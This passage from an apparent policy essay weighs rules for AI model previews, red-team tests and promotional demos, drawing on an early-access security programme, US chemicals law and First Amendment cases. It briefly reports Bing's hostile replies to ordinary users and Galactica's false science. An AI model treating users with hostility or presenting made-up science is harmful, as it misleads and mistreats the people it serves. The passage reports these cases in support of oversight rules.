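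Mosk studied Project Glasswing by comparing 13 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

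The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell mostly because more flaws were disclosed. This does not show that attacks fell, but it is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and Mosk could not see whether users had installed the patches.

The benefits were unequal. Firms outside the programme had weaker tools, and independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. Most of these researchers switched to other companies' software.

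This evidence supports giving defenders early access, but it is a weak argument against requiring a safety report, because a company can publish one on the day the preview opens without delaying anyone. The evidence is a much stronger argument against a rule that makes defenders wait months for official approval.

### A limited exemption for tests

A fourth approach would keep full duties for releases but exempt genuine tests. The EU already has such exemptions, but its exemption for unfinished software relies heavily on a warning sign, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to think signs work. American chemicals law, which Stix and colleagues describe as a precedent for AI, offers a better model.

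A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical can apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency for an exemption from the usual notice. It must show that the test will not pose an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The application specifies the maximum quantity of the chemical, how many people may receive it, how many may be exposed to it, how long the test will last and how the test differs from full commercial production.

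An AI version could limit the number of users, the amount of computing and the length of the preview. Counting exposed people separately from users would be especially useful for AI agents, because an agent that answers email for 50 testers could write to thousands of other people.

The main danger is that companies would use exemptions one after another. A developer could close a preview on Friday and open a slightly different one on Monday, so the limits should apply to all versions of a model together. Requiring approval would also slow down small tests, so a regulator could let those begin after a notification and require approval only for larger tests or more dangerous models.

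### Disclosing how a company made a demo

Rules based on access do not cover a demo that outsiders cannot use, and a capability rule does not make the demo more accurate. A separate rule could require companies to state four facts with every promotional demo:

- the exact version shown, and whether it is the version customers will get
- any editing, including shortened delays and discarded attempts
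- any human help, such as written prompts that the audience cannot see
- when the company expects to offer what it shows, or that it has no such plan.

Solaiman's warning about cherry-picked examples is a good reason to disclose discarded attempts, since a video of one success means little if the company recorded 40 failures first. Under the proposed rules, Google would have had to state on screen in its 2023 Gemini video that the model received still images and written prompts. Apple would have had to say which Siri features did not yet work.

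Many viewers would ignore these facts, as they ignore other small print. The rule would still help reporters, investors and regulators, because a company that left out an edit or falsely claimed to have a working prototype would have made a specific false statement. Complying would take little work, since the company's staff already know how they made the demo.

The US First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements to prevent deception. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court ruled that a California law requiring notices in pregnancy centres probably violated the First Amendment.

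The version shown and any editing are plain facts about a company's own advertisement, so requirements to disclose them have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. A requirement to disclose a release date is harder to defend because the date is a forecast. A rule that covered scientific papers or an executive's opinions about AI would be much more likely to be struck down. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by making disclosure voluntary and giving companies that disclose all four facts some protection from lawsuits.

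### The six cases

The comparison uses two imaginary models, one unusually good at hacking and the other an ordinary chatbot below any danger threshold.

- **Red-team test:** a developer pays ten outside experts to attack the hacking model for two weeks, before anyone knows how capable it is.
- **Partner preview:** 40 companies pay by usage to secure their software with the hacking model.
- **Experimental model:** anyone can use the chatbot free of charge, with no closing date.
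- **Unnamed model:** the chatbot appears under a codename on a comparison site for three weeks.
- **Live demo:** staff operate the hacking model on stage.
- **Edited video:** the company promotes the chatbot before anyone outside can use it.

The access column uses the stricter version of the rule, in which any outsider counts.

| Case | Access rule | Capability rule | Graduated duties | Test exemption | Demo disclosure |
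|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team test | Report due before the experts start | Unclear until someone has tested the model | Contract and strong security, because the experts are few but have deep access | Exempt | Nothing to disclose |
| Partner preview | Report due when the first partner starts | Safeguards due earlier, before staff use the model | Short report and monitoring | Not exempt, because partners use the model for real work | Covers demos in the launch publicity |
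| Experimental model | Report due on opening day | No duties | Full report, because anyone can join | Not exempt without limits on time and users | Covers demos in the launch publicity |
| Unnamed model | Report due, though publishing it could reveal the developer | No duties | Short report, because there are many users with little freedom | Exempt if the site stays within the limits | Version due if the company advertises the score |
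| Live demo | No duties | Safeguards already due, with or without a demo | No duties | Not needed | Version, human help and availability |
| Edited video | No duties | No duties | No duties | Not needed | All four facts |

The access rule works worst for the red-team test, because a public report at that stage would be premature and would discourage testing. The test exemption works better, provided the developer still has to protect the model, because experts working with the filters off could do more damage than thousands of ordinary users.

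Graduated duties are light for the partner preview because it has only 40 customers. Light duties would be a mistake for a model whose theft could cause serious harm, so a graduated law should also consider capability, as the Partnership on AI's guidance does.

The capability rule does not cover the experimental model. Galactica's false science and Bing's hostile replies fell far below a threshold for mass casualties, but both affected ordinary users. An access rule would at least have required Meta and Microsoft to report known faults when they opened those systems to users.

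The unnamed model is a harder case, because a public report could spoil a blind comparison. The law could require the developer to post a short notice for visitors and file a dated report privately with a regulator. The report would become public when the developer revealed the model's name, or after a fixed period if it never did.

The hacking model shown on stage needs safeguards because it might attack a real computer, and the audience needs to know whether staff helped it. The capability rule covers the safeguards and the disclosure rule covers the staff's help, so a law could include both without conflict. Requiring a full safety report for the edited video would delay the announcement without telling viewers what the company had cut.
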